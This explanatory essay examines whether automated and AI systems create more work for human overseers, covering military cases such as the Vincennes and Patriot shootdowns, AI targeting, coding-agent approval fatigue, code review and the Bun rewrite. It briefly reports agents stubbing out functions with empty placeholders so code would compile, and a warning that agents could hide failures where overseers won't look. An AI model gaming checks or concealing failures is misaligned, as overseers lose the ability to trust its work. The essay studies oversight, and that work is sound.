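Armed forces have used highly automated systems for decades. Their records provide evidence about how many people such a system needs and, separately, how well those people supervise it. A surveillance drone may have a staff of more than a hundred, hardly any of whom correct the machine, while the few people who operate a missile battery may have one minute to stop it from shooting down a friendly aircraft.

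### The people around an unmanned aircraft

Blackhurst, Gresham and Stone described in the Armed Forces Journal an "autonomy paradox", in which labour-saving systems need more people. Their main example was the unmanned aircraft, which carries a camera without a crew but needs several shifts of operators, maintainers and intelligence analysts on the ground.

They also cited a rule that the computer scientist Robin Murphy derived from studies of search-and-rescue robots. It holds that any deployed robot will be less autonomous than intended, which creates or worsens a shortage of ways to coordinate with the people involved. Suppose designers expect a robot to search a collapsed building alone, but it keeps getting stuck in doorways. Someone now has to steer it, perhaps without a suitable screen or radio link, because nobody planned for a driver. Under this rule, the extra work arises because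 the robot is less autonomous than intended, so the rule gives no reason to expect extra work from a robot that does reach its target.

The best-known staffing figures come from the Defense Science Board's *The Role of Autonomy in DoD Systems* (2012). The board, a committee that advises the Pentagon, found that it was not uncommon for 170 people to support a single combat air patrol, or orbit, which keeps a drone over an area around the clock. Planners had expected to fly 20 orbits, but demand had grown to 85. At 170 people each, that growth would raise the number of people needed from 3,400 to 14,450. The Air Force said its most critical staffing problem was staffing its unmanned aircraft.

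These aircraft had little autonomy. Their designers built them as remotely operated prototypes and gave little thought to which mental tasks a computer could take over. The armed forces then rushed them into combat, used them in unplanned ways, and added staff to work around their limits. The figure of 170 is therefore poor evidence that greater autonomy requires more people.

The board expected more autonomy to save labour if designers planned the human role properly. It suggested that automating take-off and landing could cut the cost of operating a Predator drone by 30%. It also thought existing software could replace the two full-time operators of a small drone with one part-time operator handling several. But it warned against assuming that a machine simply takes a person's place, because the machine also changes everyone else's work, responsibilities and training.

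Murphy co-chaired the task force that produced the board's findings, so they are not independent support for Murphy's rule. David Woods, who had written about the law of stretched systems, was also a member. Murphy and Shields's (2012) briefing slides, *Task Force on the Role of Autonomy in the DoD Systems*, list coordination problems that "may require more people or investment" among the consequences of unmanned systems.

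### What the extra people do

Jack Watling, a land warfare researcher at the Royal United Services Institute in London, gives a more recent example in *Automation Does Not Lead to Leaner Land Forces* (2024). In June 2022, he accompanied a Ukrainian unit that wanted to fly a camera drone over Russian positions. The drone was autonomous, but eight people had to drive into no-man's land, set up a communications array and stay there for several hours. They included an operator, a technician, a communications specialist and soldiers to protect the group. Other people surveyed the area for radio signals before the flight and analysed the pictures afterwards.

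According to Watling, by the 2010s one orbit of a Reaper, a larger American drone, could involve up to 150 people. The two accounts and the board's suggest four main groups of support staff besides the guards.

| Group | Work | Main reason for needing them |
|---|---|---|
| Operators | Fly the aircraft and aim its sensors | The aircraft can't do all of this alone, and long missions need several shifts |
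| Maintainers | Repair the aircraft, electronics and software | The equipment is complex and breaks down |
| Communications staff | Set up radio links and plan around jamming | The crew is far from the aircraft, and the enemy tries to cut the link |
| Analysts | Turn pictures and signals into intelligence | The aircraft collects far more data than anyone used before |

Only a few of these people control the aircraft. A Reaper has a pilot and a sensor operator, and a long mission often needs three or four such crews, which makes six to eight people out of 150. The Defense Science Board reported that about a third of the staff supporting Air Force drones processed sensor data, which would be about 50 people on an orbit of 150.

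Much of the growth came from new uses of this data. Watling writes that Predators and Reapers at first seemed to need less labour than crewed aircraft providing the same coverage, partly because nobody had to stand by to rescue a pilot. Then users noticed that a drone watching one spot could also photograph a much wider area and intercept signals, and making sense of all this took many analysts and technicians. An analyst who studies photographs of a road has that job because the drone can photograph the road for days, not because the drone needs correcting.

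The extra analysts fit the workload claim only in the sense that cheaper collection led armed forces to collect more data. They are little evidence of whether automated flight needs more correction. Later developments also complicate the claim, because Watling reports that automated analysis has reduced the number of people per orbit, although more people still work on the data than in earlier aerial reconnaissance.

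Watling argues that adding robots to an infantry squad makes it more lethal but not necessarily smaller. He imagines a squad of 12 in three teams that receives a robotic machine gun and a small drone. Two teams still have to storm trenches and take prisoners, which the robot can't do. The third could let the robot do most of the shooting, but someone has to watch it, because such machines misjudge their surroundings. In trials, Watling saw robots keep firing at targets they had already destroyed and get stuck at a farm gate. The person watching the robot needs a companion in case of injury, and the drone operator needs protection while looking at a screen.

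This argument rests on experience rather than a count of soldiers before and after automation, and it depends on how an army organises its robots. Watling thinks two people could oversee the firing of an antitank platoon's worth of robots, but the battalion would then need more mechanics and a vehicle to tow broken machines.

Some newer systems reduce the crew. In 2025, a Ukrainian officer told the Wall Street Journal that an operation using Swarmer's software, which lets drones coordinate an attack among themselves, took three people instead of nine. The figure comes from a single unit and counts only the team conducting the attack, not the people who maintain the drones or the software, so it doesn't show whether total work fell. But it is evidence against a general rule that more autonomy means more operators.

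### USS Vincennes

On 3 July 1988, the American cruiser USS Vincennes shot down Iran Air flight 655 over the Strait of Hormuz, killing all 290 people on board. The ship carried Aegis, a combat system whose powerful radar, computers and displays let the crew follow many aircraft at once. The US Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988) contradicts an account in the Armed Forces Journal that would make this a clear case of automation bias. In that account, Blackhurst and his co-authors wrote that Aegis identified the airliner as a fighter jet and that the tired crew were reluctant to override the computer, despite hard data to the contrary.

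Rear Admiral William Fogarty, who led the investigation, used the ship's data tapes to reconstruct what Aegis had shown and which buttons the crew had pressed. The Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats when the airliner took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. A crew member checked the signal from its transponder, which identifies an aircraft to other stations. The airliner sent a civilian code throughout its flight. But the crew member's equipment did not follow an aircraft automatically, and for almost 90 seconds it remained set to the area around the airport. It probably picked up the signal of a military aircraft on the ground there, which travelled unusually far in that day's weather. The crew member matched the code the equipment had received to Iranian F-14 fighters and announced an F-14.

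Aegis had no such code on record for the airliner. One officer suggested that the aircraft might be commercial, but nobody else in the ship's control room disputed that it was an F-14.

The second error concerned altitude. When the airliner was about 15 nautical miles away, another crew member began reporting that it was descending towards the ship. It was climbing, as the crew member's own screen would have shown. The officer who advised the captain on air defence had the same information on his console but passed on the reports without checking. Fogarty wrote that the captain might not have fired if he had relied only on the information from Aegis.

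The crew therefore trusted one another over a machine that had the right data. Medical officers who advised the investigation suggested an explanation called "scenario fulfillment", in which people who were convinced that an F-14 was attacking unconsciously distorted new information to fit. Blackhurst and his co-authors mention this explanation and acknowledge disagreement about who was at fault, but they were wrong about where the identification came from. The crew had entered the "F-14" label that Aegis carried for a time.

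The design still contributed, because the large screens in front of the captain could not show altitude in real time, so people had to look for it on a smaller display or rely on someone else's report. Admiral William Crowe, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, concluded that Aegis had worked as designed and that nobody had ever advertised it as able to identify aircraft types. But he recommended showing on the large screens whether an aircraft was climbing or descending, and separating crucial information from the rest.

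The captain had about 3 minutes and 40 seconds between learning of a possible threat and deciding to fire, and spent much of that time directing the fight with the gunboats. At one point, the ship turned so sharply at 30 knots that loose equipment fell in the control room. More accurate data was of little use to the captain, who had no time to look at it.

It is uncertain whether the correct altitude would have saved the airliner. General George Crist, who reviewed the investigation, thought that the last report of a descent may have been pivotal. Crowe doubted that it was decisive, because the aircraft was still heading for the ship and had not answered its warnings. Fogarty found no culpable conduct by the crew. That judgement deserves some caution because the military was investigating its own officers and an expensive weapon. The altitude finding is more secure because it rests on recordings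 and information from a second ship, USS Sides.

### Patriot in Iraq

In the Patriot shootdowns of 2003, the machine made the first error. Patriot is an American ground-based missile system for shooting down aircraft and ballistic missiles. In semi-automatic mode, it can't fire until an operator approves, so the operator is "in the loop." In automatic mode, it fires unless an operator stops it, so the operator is "on the loop."

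In *Patriot Wars* (2017), John Hawley, an Army psychologist who had worked on the Patriot missile system for more than 35 years, traces its automatic mode to Safeguard, an earlier defence against nuclear missiles. Safeguard was meant to fight at the edge of space during a nuclear war, where the military could accept a high risk of mistakes. Patriot works lower down, in airspace that may be full of friendly aircraft. The Army initially advised crews not to use the automatic mode, but in the 1991 Gulf War they used it against Iraqi ballistic missiles, which arrive too quickly for people to manage each step of the response.

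On the night of 22 March 2003, a British Tornado was descending towards its base in Kuwait when a Patriot battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radar. According to the Ministry of Defence's *Aircraft Accident to Royal Air Force Tornado GR MK4A ZG710* (2004), the Patriot crew had about one minute to decide whether to fire. They fired, and both airmen died. The Army had trained Patriot crews to react quickly, engage early and trust the system. If this crew had waited, the Tornado's changing path would probably have led Patriot to reclassify it.

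Commanders then tried to give people more control by keeping the launchers on standby, so that Patriot could track a target but not fire until someone made a launcher ready. On 2 April, interference between radars produced a false ballistic missile on the screen. As Hawley recounts, an officer at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready," intending only to prepare. But the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor's own seeker found a US Navy F-18, and the interceptor hit the plane, killing the pilot.

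This second case illustrates the claim about difficulty more clearly. The commanders had added a human step, but the officer did not know, or forgot under pressure, that taking this step now amounted to an order to fire. An Army board recommended a reprimand for failing to stop the missile after launch. Hawley thought the recommendation was unfair because the board was judging the officer in hindsight and the crews had done what the Army had taught them.

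### Few errors, but many wrong alarms

American Patriot units fired at 11 targets during the war, and two of them (18%) were friendly aircraft. Hawley (2007) called this rate unacceptable in *Looking Back at 20 Years of MANPRINT on Patriot*. The other nine targets were ballistic missiles, and the Defense Science Board (2005) judged that Patriot had stopped eight of them and probably the ninth.

Coalition aircraft made 41,000 flights, so the same two shootdowns amount to one for every 20,500 flights. Because there were only nine real missiles, even this low rate made nearly one engagement in five wrong. If a future war brought the same number of flights and the same error rate, but only two enemy missiles, half of Patriot's engagements would hit friendly aircraft. Crews who judged the system by how rarely it misidentified passing aircraft would greatly overestimate how often it was right when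 it called for them to fire.

Automation was one of several causes. The device that identified the Tornado as friendly had a fault that the aircrew did not know about. If it had worked, Patriot would not have classified the aircraft as a missile. The Patriot battery's communications equipment was still on its way from the United States, so the battery's crew had to contact headquarters through a neighbouring battery and had a poor view of the wider airspace. They also had not loaded one set of identification codes. The Ministry of Defence also criticised the software's criteria for classifying missiles, which covered anti-radiation missiles from around the world instead of the ones Iraq might have.

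Even so, the Army had left its crews badly prepared to notice such mistakes. In a 2003 briefing reported in Government Executive's *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (2003), the Army said that officers had trained mainly against ballistic missiles for 12 years and that some skills needed to track all aircraft had "atrophied". This directly supports the idea that skills fade without use, but it is the Army's own explanation and not a measurement.

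Hawley puts more of the blame on decisions made years earlier. In an example of the left-over principle, the designers had automated functions without working out what would be left for the operators, whether people could do it or how to train them. Operational tests had revealed that Patriot sometimes misclassified aircraft, but this information did not reach the training courses. After Patriot's apparent success in 1991, the Army reduced the training and experience of its crews, although Bainbridge had advised the opposite.

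Hawley had warned of these problems in an unpublished 1992 paper. He reports that one of the Army's investigators later told him the paper had predicted everything that happened, though this calls for some caution because it is his account of his own foresight. He also writes that specialists can predict the kinds of error well, but not when errors will happen or how many there will be.

### More human control has a cost

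After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred Patriot units from firing without its permission, even in self-defence. The units shot down no more friendly aircraft, but they also did not fire again during the war. Hawley points out that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask for permission, and that it was lucky no more arrived. He thinks a high level of automation is clearly necessary when many missiles attack at once, because people could not approve each shot fast enough.

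The Defense Science Board recommended giving operators more control, with new software, displays and training to support it. The Army began training crews to question Patriot's classifications, but did not make the training much longer. A decade after the war, DOT&E, the Pentagon's office for operational testing, still found training inadequate for complex engagements. Hawley reported in 2017 that similar incidents still occurred in tests, especially when operators faced a situation they had not practised.

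Advising the Patriot crew to trust their system less might have saved the Tornado, but the same advice would not have helped the Vincennes crew, who needed to pay more attention to theirs. Both crews needed a quick way to check their beliefs against separate evidence. This could have been an altitude reading on the main screen for the Vincennes crew, and a working link to people who knew where friendly aircraft were flying for the Patriot crew.

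### AI-assisted targeting

The Vincennes and Patriot crews had little time because they thought something was about to hit them. Commanders usually have more choice in planned attacks. AI systems now search intelligence for people, buildings and vehicles to attack, and military staff decide whether to approve these targets. *Why it's hard for humans to have the final say over AI*, a 2026 commentary in The Straits Times, warns that such systems can vastly increase the number of potential targets even when people make the final decision. They can also shorten the "kill chain", the steps between finding a target and attacking it, from hours to minutes or seconds.

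Public figures on review times are scarce, and most come from journalists' interviews. The best-known figures concern Israel's war in Gaza. Aviv Kochavi, a former chief of staff of the Israeli military, said in 2023 that the military had once produced 50 targets a year in Gaza, and that an AI system had produced 100 in one day during the 2021 fighting. He said the military attacked about half of those 100.

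In April 2024, +972 Magazine and Local Call published interviews with six Israeli intelligence officers about another system, Lavender, which rated how likely people were to be militants. According to the officers, it marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspects early in the war. One said he spent about 20 seconds on each target, mainly to confirm that the person was a man. The officers also said the military knew from a sample that Lavender was wrong in about 10% of cases.

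One person could review 37,000 names in about 206 hours at 20 seconds each, but would need more than 6,000 hours at ten minutes each. If the 10% error rate held for the whole list, about 3,700 people on it were not militants, and checking whether each person was male would identify few of them. However, the list is not a count of people attacked, and 20 seconds may not have been typical of every unit or stage of the war.

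The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants or predict whether someone is one. It described Lavender as a database for cross-referencing intelligence, and said its analysts must independently verify that each target meets the requirements of international law. The two accounts disagree about what Lavender does, but their descriptions of human review could both be true, because an officer could follow a rule requiring an independent check and still spend only seconds on it.

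The US military's Maven Smart System combines data from satellites, drones and other sensors and uses AI to pick out possible targets. In 2024, a targeting officer told Bloomberg that he could approve as many as 80 targets an hour with Maven, compared with 30 without it. That leaves an average of 45 seconds for each target instead of two minutes. Schuyler Moore, then chief technology officer of US Central Command, told Bloomberg that a person checks the result of every step that involves AI.

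Maven is also a strong example of automation reducing the number of people needed. A 2024 study by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology found that an Army targeting cell of about 20 people using Maven in exercises could match the output of one that had needed more than 2,000 during the 2003 invasion of Iraq. Exercises are easier than war, and the smaller figure leaves out the engineers who build and maintain the software. But these differences can't account for so large a gap, which contradicts the claim that more automation means more human work.

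The saving in labour also makes supervision harder to judge. In the workload formula, the number of actions can rise while the minutes per case fall. An officer who approves 80 targets in an hour has an average of 45 seconds for each, compared with two minutes for an officer who approves 30. The shorter time may be enough if officers used to spend most of the two minutes looking for evidence that Maven has already gathered, but not if they spent it checking whether the object in the picture was really a tank. Armed forces could test this by adding known errors to the targets in an exercise and counting how many the officers catch at each speed.

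## Do AI agents create more work for the people who oversee them?

A developer who uses an AI agent faces decisions much like the targeting officer's, though the stakes are usually far lower. An AI agent is an AI system that uses software tools to carry out multi-step tasks. Researchers have mostly studied coding agents, which search through a program, change it, test it and correct their own mistakes faster than anyone can read. The developer writes less code but has to decide what to check.

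### One session, step by step

Suppose an online shop sometimes charges customers twice, and a developer asks a coding agent to fix this. The agent first proposes a plan. It then makes a series of tool calls (single actions such as opening a file or running a test), stopping to ask permission before some of them. Finally, it hands over the changed code with a summary.

| Stage | What the agent does | What the developer has to check |
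|---|---|---|
| Plan | Proposes to ignore a second payment that arrives within a minute of the first | Whether repeated clicks really cause the fault, and whether customers ever pay twice on purpose |
| Tool calls | Searches the code, edits four files and runs the tests | Whether the agent is keeping to the plan and leaving unrelated code alone |
| Permission request | Asks to run a command that empties the payments database before a test | Whether the command will empty the test database or the real one |
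| Final output | Reports that it has fixed the fault and that all tests pass | Whether the code does what the summary describes, and whether any test tries to pay twice |

Someone who recognises the database's name can judge the permission request in seconds, but a mistake could destroy the shop's records. The final check may take an hour, because the developer has to understand code that they did not write. *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes two shortcuts that experienced developers take: treating the plan as a reliable account of what the agent will do, and assuming that code is correct if it passes its tests. A developer who took both shortcuts here would accept a faulty fix if the tests did not include paying twice.

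### What people approve and when they interrupt

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, originally asked for approval before it ran commands or changed files. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes the resulting "approval fatigue", in which people stop paying close attention to what they approve. According to Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), users approve 97% of permission requests but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents.

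Even a careful reviewer can have a high approval rate. If one command in a thousand were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9% of them. Anthropic therefore ran a test with 1,053 paid testers, who knew they were being evaluated but not on what. Partway through each session, one permission request showed a clearly dangerous command. Only 143 testers (13.6%) refused it. About 17% refused when the command appeared early in a session, compared with about 5% when it appeared after 50 or more requests.

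The testers were not working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than a developer whose database is at stake. Each tester saw only one dangerous command, so the early and late figures come from different people, and those who got through 50 requests may have been quicker to click from the start. Anthropic published the results to justify replacing most permission requests with an automatic check. Even so, the share of testers who refused would have to be almost four times as high for people to catch half of the dangerous commands.

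The rejected plans suggest that people still use their judgement when the agent asks about something they care about. A developer knows what the shop needs and can dislike a plan for many reasons, whereas most commands are routine. But a user may also reject a plan that contains no mistake because they prefer another approach.

Experienced users supervise AI agents differently from new ones. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, and that this share rises to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users interrupt more often, in about 9% of turns compared with 5% among people with around 10 sessions. A turn is one stretch of work, from when the agent starts until it stops. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each action to watching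 the agent and stepping in.

It is plausible that people are watching for errors, but the interruptions are weak evidence of it. The most common reason for interrupting was to supply missing technical context or a correction (32%), followed by the agent being slow, stalling or doing too much (17%). Others interrupted because they had received enough help to continue alone. Experienced users may also set longer tasks, which leave more time to interrupt, and people who reach 750 sessions may have differed from other users from the start.

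Among Anthropic's staff, the average number of human interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3 between August and December 2025, while the agent's success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. This counts against the claim that agents create more work for the people who oversee them, at least within a single session. The total number of interventions also fell only if the number of sessions grew by less than 64%.

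Claude Code stopped to ask for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest, most commonly so that the user could choose between approaches. Answering these escalations takes more thought than approving a command, but people supervised a smaller share of the individual steps on complex tasks. Among customers who build their own agents on Anthropic's models, 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on complex ones.

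Only 0.8% of those customers' tool calls appeared to be irreversible, such as sending an email to a client. A person who approves 1,000 of these calls one by one would therefore spend nearly all of the effort on reversible ones, and only about eight approvals would matter much. This fits the importance claim, although a Claude model made the classifications without information about every safeguard or consequence.

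### Does oversight wear out the overseer?

Mitchell and her co-authors, who work at the AI company Hugging Face and the research institute Data & Society, sum up their argument as "oversight degrades the overseer". They extend Bainbridge's thesis to AI agents, arguing that people who use an agent lose practice in the skills they need to oversee it, such as understanding the task, following a long series of actions and noticing when one is wrong.

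Unlike the operator of Bainbridge's plant, whose duty is to keep the plant safe, the user of an agent has two jobs. The developer at the online shop wants the repair finished but is also supposed to stop the agent if something looks wrong, so each careful check delays the developer's own work.

Mitchell and colleagues add a feedback loop that Bainbridge did not foresee. A tired developer might approve a plan because its summary reads well, and the company behind the agent might count that approval as a success and use it to train the next version. Training would then favour plans that are confidently worded, simplified and easy to skim, giving the next developer even less reason to look closely. This can happen without anyone intending it, whenever approval differs from the careful judgement it is meant to represent. Mitchell and colleagues also warn that an agent able to predict which parts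 of its work its overseer won't inspect could confine its failures to those parts.

Their position paper has stronger evidence for some of these steps than for others. They cite studies in which people relied on wrong suggestions, took fluent writing or citations as a sign of accuracy, and preferred AI models that agreed with them. They also cite early evidence that people who wrote essays with a language model showed reduced brain connectivity, and developers' accounts of how tedious supervising agents is. These findings make it plausible that people check agents poorly. The claim that months of overseeing agents make the same people worse at it is an inference from that evidence.

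Anthropic's testers refused fewer commands late in a session, but this could be ordinary fatigue that disappears overnight rather than a lasting decline in oversight. A lasting decline would have time to develop, since Claude Code users spend an average of 20 hours a week with the tool, according to Anthropic. A direct test would measure how many planted errors developers catch before they start using agents and a year later, with a comparison group that works without them.

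The feedback loop is more speculative, and Mitchell and colleagues call it "potential". People tend to prefer agreeable and confident answers, so training models on their approval could make the models harder to oversee, but the paper does not report a case of this. Developers can also train agents on other signals, such as whether the code passes hidden tests. Mitchell and colleagues note that companies increasingly train models on feedback from other AI models, which they see as a reason to doubt that human feedback will correct the models' faults. But relying more on AI feedback would also reduce the influence of careless human approvals on training.

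One objection is that people will adapt to agents, as they learned how far to trust search engines. The reply is that a search engine returns a document for the user to evaluate, whereas an agent takes actions that the user has to authorise partway through a long plan. This explains why adapting to agents is harder, but not why people should fail to do it, and changes in how experienced users supervise Claude Code may be an early sign that they are adapting. Overseers also have to adapt to models that keep changing, and the UK AI Security Institute reported in December 2026 that frontier models are becoming harder to monitor.

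They recommend that developers and employers treat overseers' needs as just as important as what the agent can do. This recommendation doesn't depend on the feedback loop, or even on a permanent loss of skill, because a company that relies on people's approval has a problem if they miss most dangerous commands after an hour of clicking.

### Where the work goes in a software company

Developers usually submit a change as a pull request, which someone else reviews before merging it into the project. If agents speed up code writing, reviewers receive more pull requests.

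*AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) examines a software company whose chief technology officer told engineers in June 2025 to double their merged pull requests within a year. Using records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests, it compares each developer's output before and after adopting AI tools with that of colleagues whose use had not changed. Output rose by about 12% when a developer started using AI and continued to grow with use. The company came close to its target after ten months.

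The number of pull requests per reviewer also doubled. Automated review soon covered more pull requests than human review did, and the remaining human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment. In the workload formula, the number of cases rose but the time per case may have fallen, so the hours spent on review did not necessarily double.

Quality did not visibly decline. The share of changes that developers later reversed stayed flat, as did the fixes they made after merging. This may mean that the comments reviewers no longer made would have added little, or that automated review had replaced them. Reversals also reflect only the faults that someone has found. If a developer submits twice as many changes, a constant reversal rate still means about twice as many reversals.

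The company gave its staff unlimited use of commercial AI tools, so He and colleagues regard it as an unusually favourable case. Developers also chose when to adopt the tools, which makes the exact size of the effect uncertain.

Other companies report long delays. *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026) cites figures on 22,000 developers from Faros AI, which sells software for measuring developers' work. The median time a pull request spent in review rose by 441.5% between each organisation's periods of lowest and highest AI use, and the number merged without any review rose by 31.3%. A pull request can spend most of its review time waiting, so, as in the queue formula, reviewers' hours may have increased only slightly.

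In public projects on GitHub, the largest site for sharing code, AI agents' pull requests tend to merge faster than people's, but this may not mean they take less work to oversee. *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from all five agents it studied merged faster on average than those from people. *3100 Opinions on Code Review in an AI World* (2026) found a lower median time to merge for agents' pull requests in every month it covered. Agents' pull requests were also less likely to receive any review, although the gap was narrowing, and a pull request that nobody reviews can merge at once. Time to merge also leaves out the pull requests that people reviewed and rejected.

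The AI agents' pull requests that people do discuss seem to take more effort. Pull requests from four of the five agents drew more comments than those from people. *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026) cites an analysis of 278,790 review conversations in which human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code.

Nobody has measured the total number of hours well. METR (2026), a research organisation that evaluates AI models, tried to measure how much AI speeds up developers but found the data unreliable. Developers increasingly declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI, and those who ran several agents at once could not reliably report how long they spent on each task. METR thought AI was probably speeding developers up more than before. If so, some of the time saved on writing code may offset the extra reviewing, but reviewers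 who write little code won't notice the saving.

### Open-source maintainers

In open-source projects, an AI agent may save one person time while creating review work for a stranger. Anyone can propose a change, and the maintainers, often volunteers, decide whether to accept it. Suppose a contributor spends two minutes asking an agent for a change, and a maintainer needs half an hour to review it. The contributor may have saved a day of programming, but without the agent, the maintainer might never have had that change to review.

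*What Will Replace Pull Requests?* cites GitHub figures showing that agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month on the site in June 2026. Many take maintainers almost no effort. *Early-Stage Prediction of Review Effort in AI-Generated Pull Requests* (2026) examined 33,707 pull requests by agents and found that 28.3% merged instantly. In other cases, the maintainer gave feedback but the agent never submitted a revision, so the maintainer's time was wasted. The paper calls this an "attention tax".

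Adding an AI reviewer does not necessarily reduce maintainers' work. *Does the AI Reviewer Alleviate or Aggravate the Maintenance Burden?* (2026) compared maintainers who had begun using GitHub's Copilot reviewer with those who had not yet started. After adoption, maintainers reviewed about 10% more pull requests and about 14% more comments on each, or roughly a quarter more comments in all. Pull requests from people rose sharply in the first month and later fell below those of the comparison group, while pull requests from bots kept increasing. Projects may adopt an AI reviewer when they expect more contributions, so the tool might not have caused the whole increase.

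This is some of the clearest evidence for the workload claim, because the extra work falls on people who were already reviewing by hand and gain little from faster coding. Projects can refuse this work. Ladybird, a web browser project, accepts code only from its own maintainers, and GitHub now lets projects limit pull requests from outsiders or turn them off. Maintainers then have less to review, but they also lose careful contributions from outsiders.

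### What oversight costs at a bank

Outside software, the best-known figure comes from McKinsey's *Where AI agents pay off*, which says human oversight makes up 70–75% of the variable costs, those that rise with each run, of an AI agent performing a customer service task in banking. Token costs, the charges for the text that the AI model processes, account for another 20–25%. The figure does not apply to AI agents in general, and it excludes the costs of infrastructure and of maintaining the agent. McKinsey bases it on experience with clients and does not explain the calculation.

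The Tribune's *Agentic AI could strengthen financial-crime prevention, but governance, cost hurdles limit adoption* also cites the figure, from a later McKinsey study of financial crime, so readers could think it measures checks for money laundering. The same study estimates that agents could cut the time banks spend verifying customers' identities by 30–70%.

Oversight's share of the total cost is also a poor measure of how much work people do. Suppose oversight costs 75 cents per run and tokens cost 25 cents. If the price of tokens halves, oversight rises from 75% to 86% of the total, even though the amount of work stays the same. The share can also fall without any change in work if spending on tokens rises. CNA's *Banks seek to rein in soaring AI agent costs, McKinsey says* reports that banks' spending on tokens could easily reach 20% of their total labour costs, partly because agents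 use tokens to communicate with each other.

McKinsey's other example counts against the workload claim. McKinsey expects experts to review 10–20% of the runs when a bank uses agents to open accounts for new customers, yet the total cost per customer can still fall from about $50–150 to about $10–30. Even if oversight made up three quarters of the highest new cost, it would come to $22.50, less than half of the lowest old cost. The bank would need about five times as many new customers before its total spending returned to the old level. These are illustrative estimates, and money is only a rough guide to hours because the reviewing experts may earn more than the staff they replace.

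Banks and other companies may not keep up even this much checking. The Cyprus Mail reports on a survey by the market research firm IDC in which 70–74% of finance respondents either reviewed only exceptions or kept people involved in most decisions. These two approaches require very different amounts of work, so the combined figure can't show how much checking people do. IDC warns of both overload and complacency.

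### Half a million lines and one engineer

The need for oversight also depends on which tasks agents can finish correctly. METR reported in November 2026 that public models could complete some tasks that would take a skilled person up to 27 hours, with a success rate of about 50% at that length. If a developer gives an agent a 27-hour task, reviews the result and does the work by hand when the agent fails, the expected human time is the review plus 13.5 hours. The agent therefore saves time if the review takes less than 13.5 hours. This assumes the reviewer can tell success from failure, which is easier on METR's tasks than on many others because those tasks have checkable answers.

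Real projects also require code that others can maintain. FrontierCode 2.0, a benchmark from the company Cognition, grades whether a project's maintainers would merge an AI-written change. Claude Fable 5.2, the best model in Anthropic's November 2026 comparison, scored 49.1%. So someone still has to check which changes are good enough, even when the agent wrote nearly all of the code.

A much larger job needed little supervision. In May 2026, Jarred Sumner moved Bun, a widely used tool for running JavaScript programs, from the programming language Zig to Rust. The old version had 535,496 lines of code. *Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) reports that up to 64 copies of Claude worked at once and that the new version passed all of Bun's tests after 11 days. Sumner estimates that three engineers who knew the code would have needed about a year.

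That would be around 660 working days. The agents ran day and night, but even if each of the 11 days counts as two working days for Sumner, the port took about a thirtieth of that human time. The estimate is his own, and he works for Anthropic, which owns Bun, but it would have to be too high by a very large factor to reverse the result.

Several things made this possible. Bun's existing test suite had more than a million checks and was written in TypeScript, so it worked on the new version without translation. The old code also specified almost exactly what the new code had to do. Sumner, who had created Bun, spent about three hours working out with Claude how to translate its patterns into Rust. He tried the method on three of the 1,448 files before starting on the rest. For each agent that wrote code, at least two others looked for faults in that agent's code without seeing its reasoning.

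Sumner read some of the code himself but mostly watched the process. When agents began to disrupt each other's work, he had their instructions changed to forbid the commands that caused this. Later, some agents got code to compile by replacing functions with empty placeholders. He changed the reviewing agents' instructions, and the problem stopped within a few hours. Each of these interventions affected work across the whole program, so the port supports the importance claim, but it is strong evidence against the workload claim.

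Few projects have the advantages that Bun's port to Rust had. Gergely says in *What can we learn from Bun's rapid Rust rewrite with AI?* that repeating it would require a motivated engineer who knows the code very well, an extremely robust test suite and a willingness to spend heavily on tokens. Bun's port used about $165,000 worth of tokens at public prices. A team building a new product has no old version to compare it with, and its tests can't show whether customers will want it.

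In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Kelley (2026), who created Zig, raises a sharper objection, asking how tests that had missed so many bugs in the old code could justify trusting a million lines that people had not reviewed. This is a good reason not to assume the new version has no bugs. But a port mainly has to behave like the original, and tests can detect many differences between two versions even if both contain the same bugs. The tests still missed some differences, and Sumner lists 19 known regressions, things that had worked before and no longer did, all of which the team fixed. One arose because Rust removes certain checks, along with any code inside them, from the finished program, whereas Zig had still run that code.

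Whether the agents saved work also depends on what the port is compared with. Sumner writes that the team would never have ported Bun by hand, because it could not stop other work for a year. The agents therefore did not spare three engineers a year's work. Compared with leaving Bun in Zig, the port added 11 days of supervision and 19 regressions to repair. The team may recover that time if Rust prevents the memory errors that engineers used to fix one by one.

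## Which designs make human intervention rarer or more effective?

Designers can try to make interventions rarer or make the remaining ones easier to perform. Either way, they first need to know whether keeping a person in the task improves the result.

### Does adding a person help?

In *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?*, Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2024) combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. The experiments tested people alone, AI alone and the two together. They measured each difference as Hedges' g, roughly the gap between two average scores divided by their standard deviation. On average, the combinations did better than people alone (g = 0.64) but worse than whichever of the two was better alone (g = −0.23).

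Combining people with AI produced better results than either alone when people were better at the task (g = 0.46), but worse results than the AI alone when the AI was better (g = −0.54). In one study, people classified pictures of birds with 81% accuracy and the AI with 73%, and together they reached 90%. In the same study, people spotted fake hotel reviews with 55% accuracy and the AI with 73%, but together they reached 69%. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect that people who are worse than the AI at a task are also bad at judging when to overrule it.

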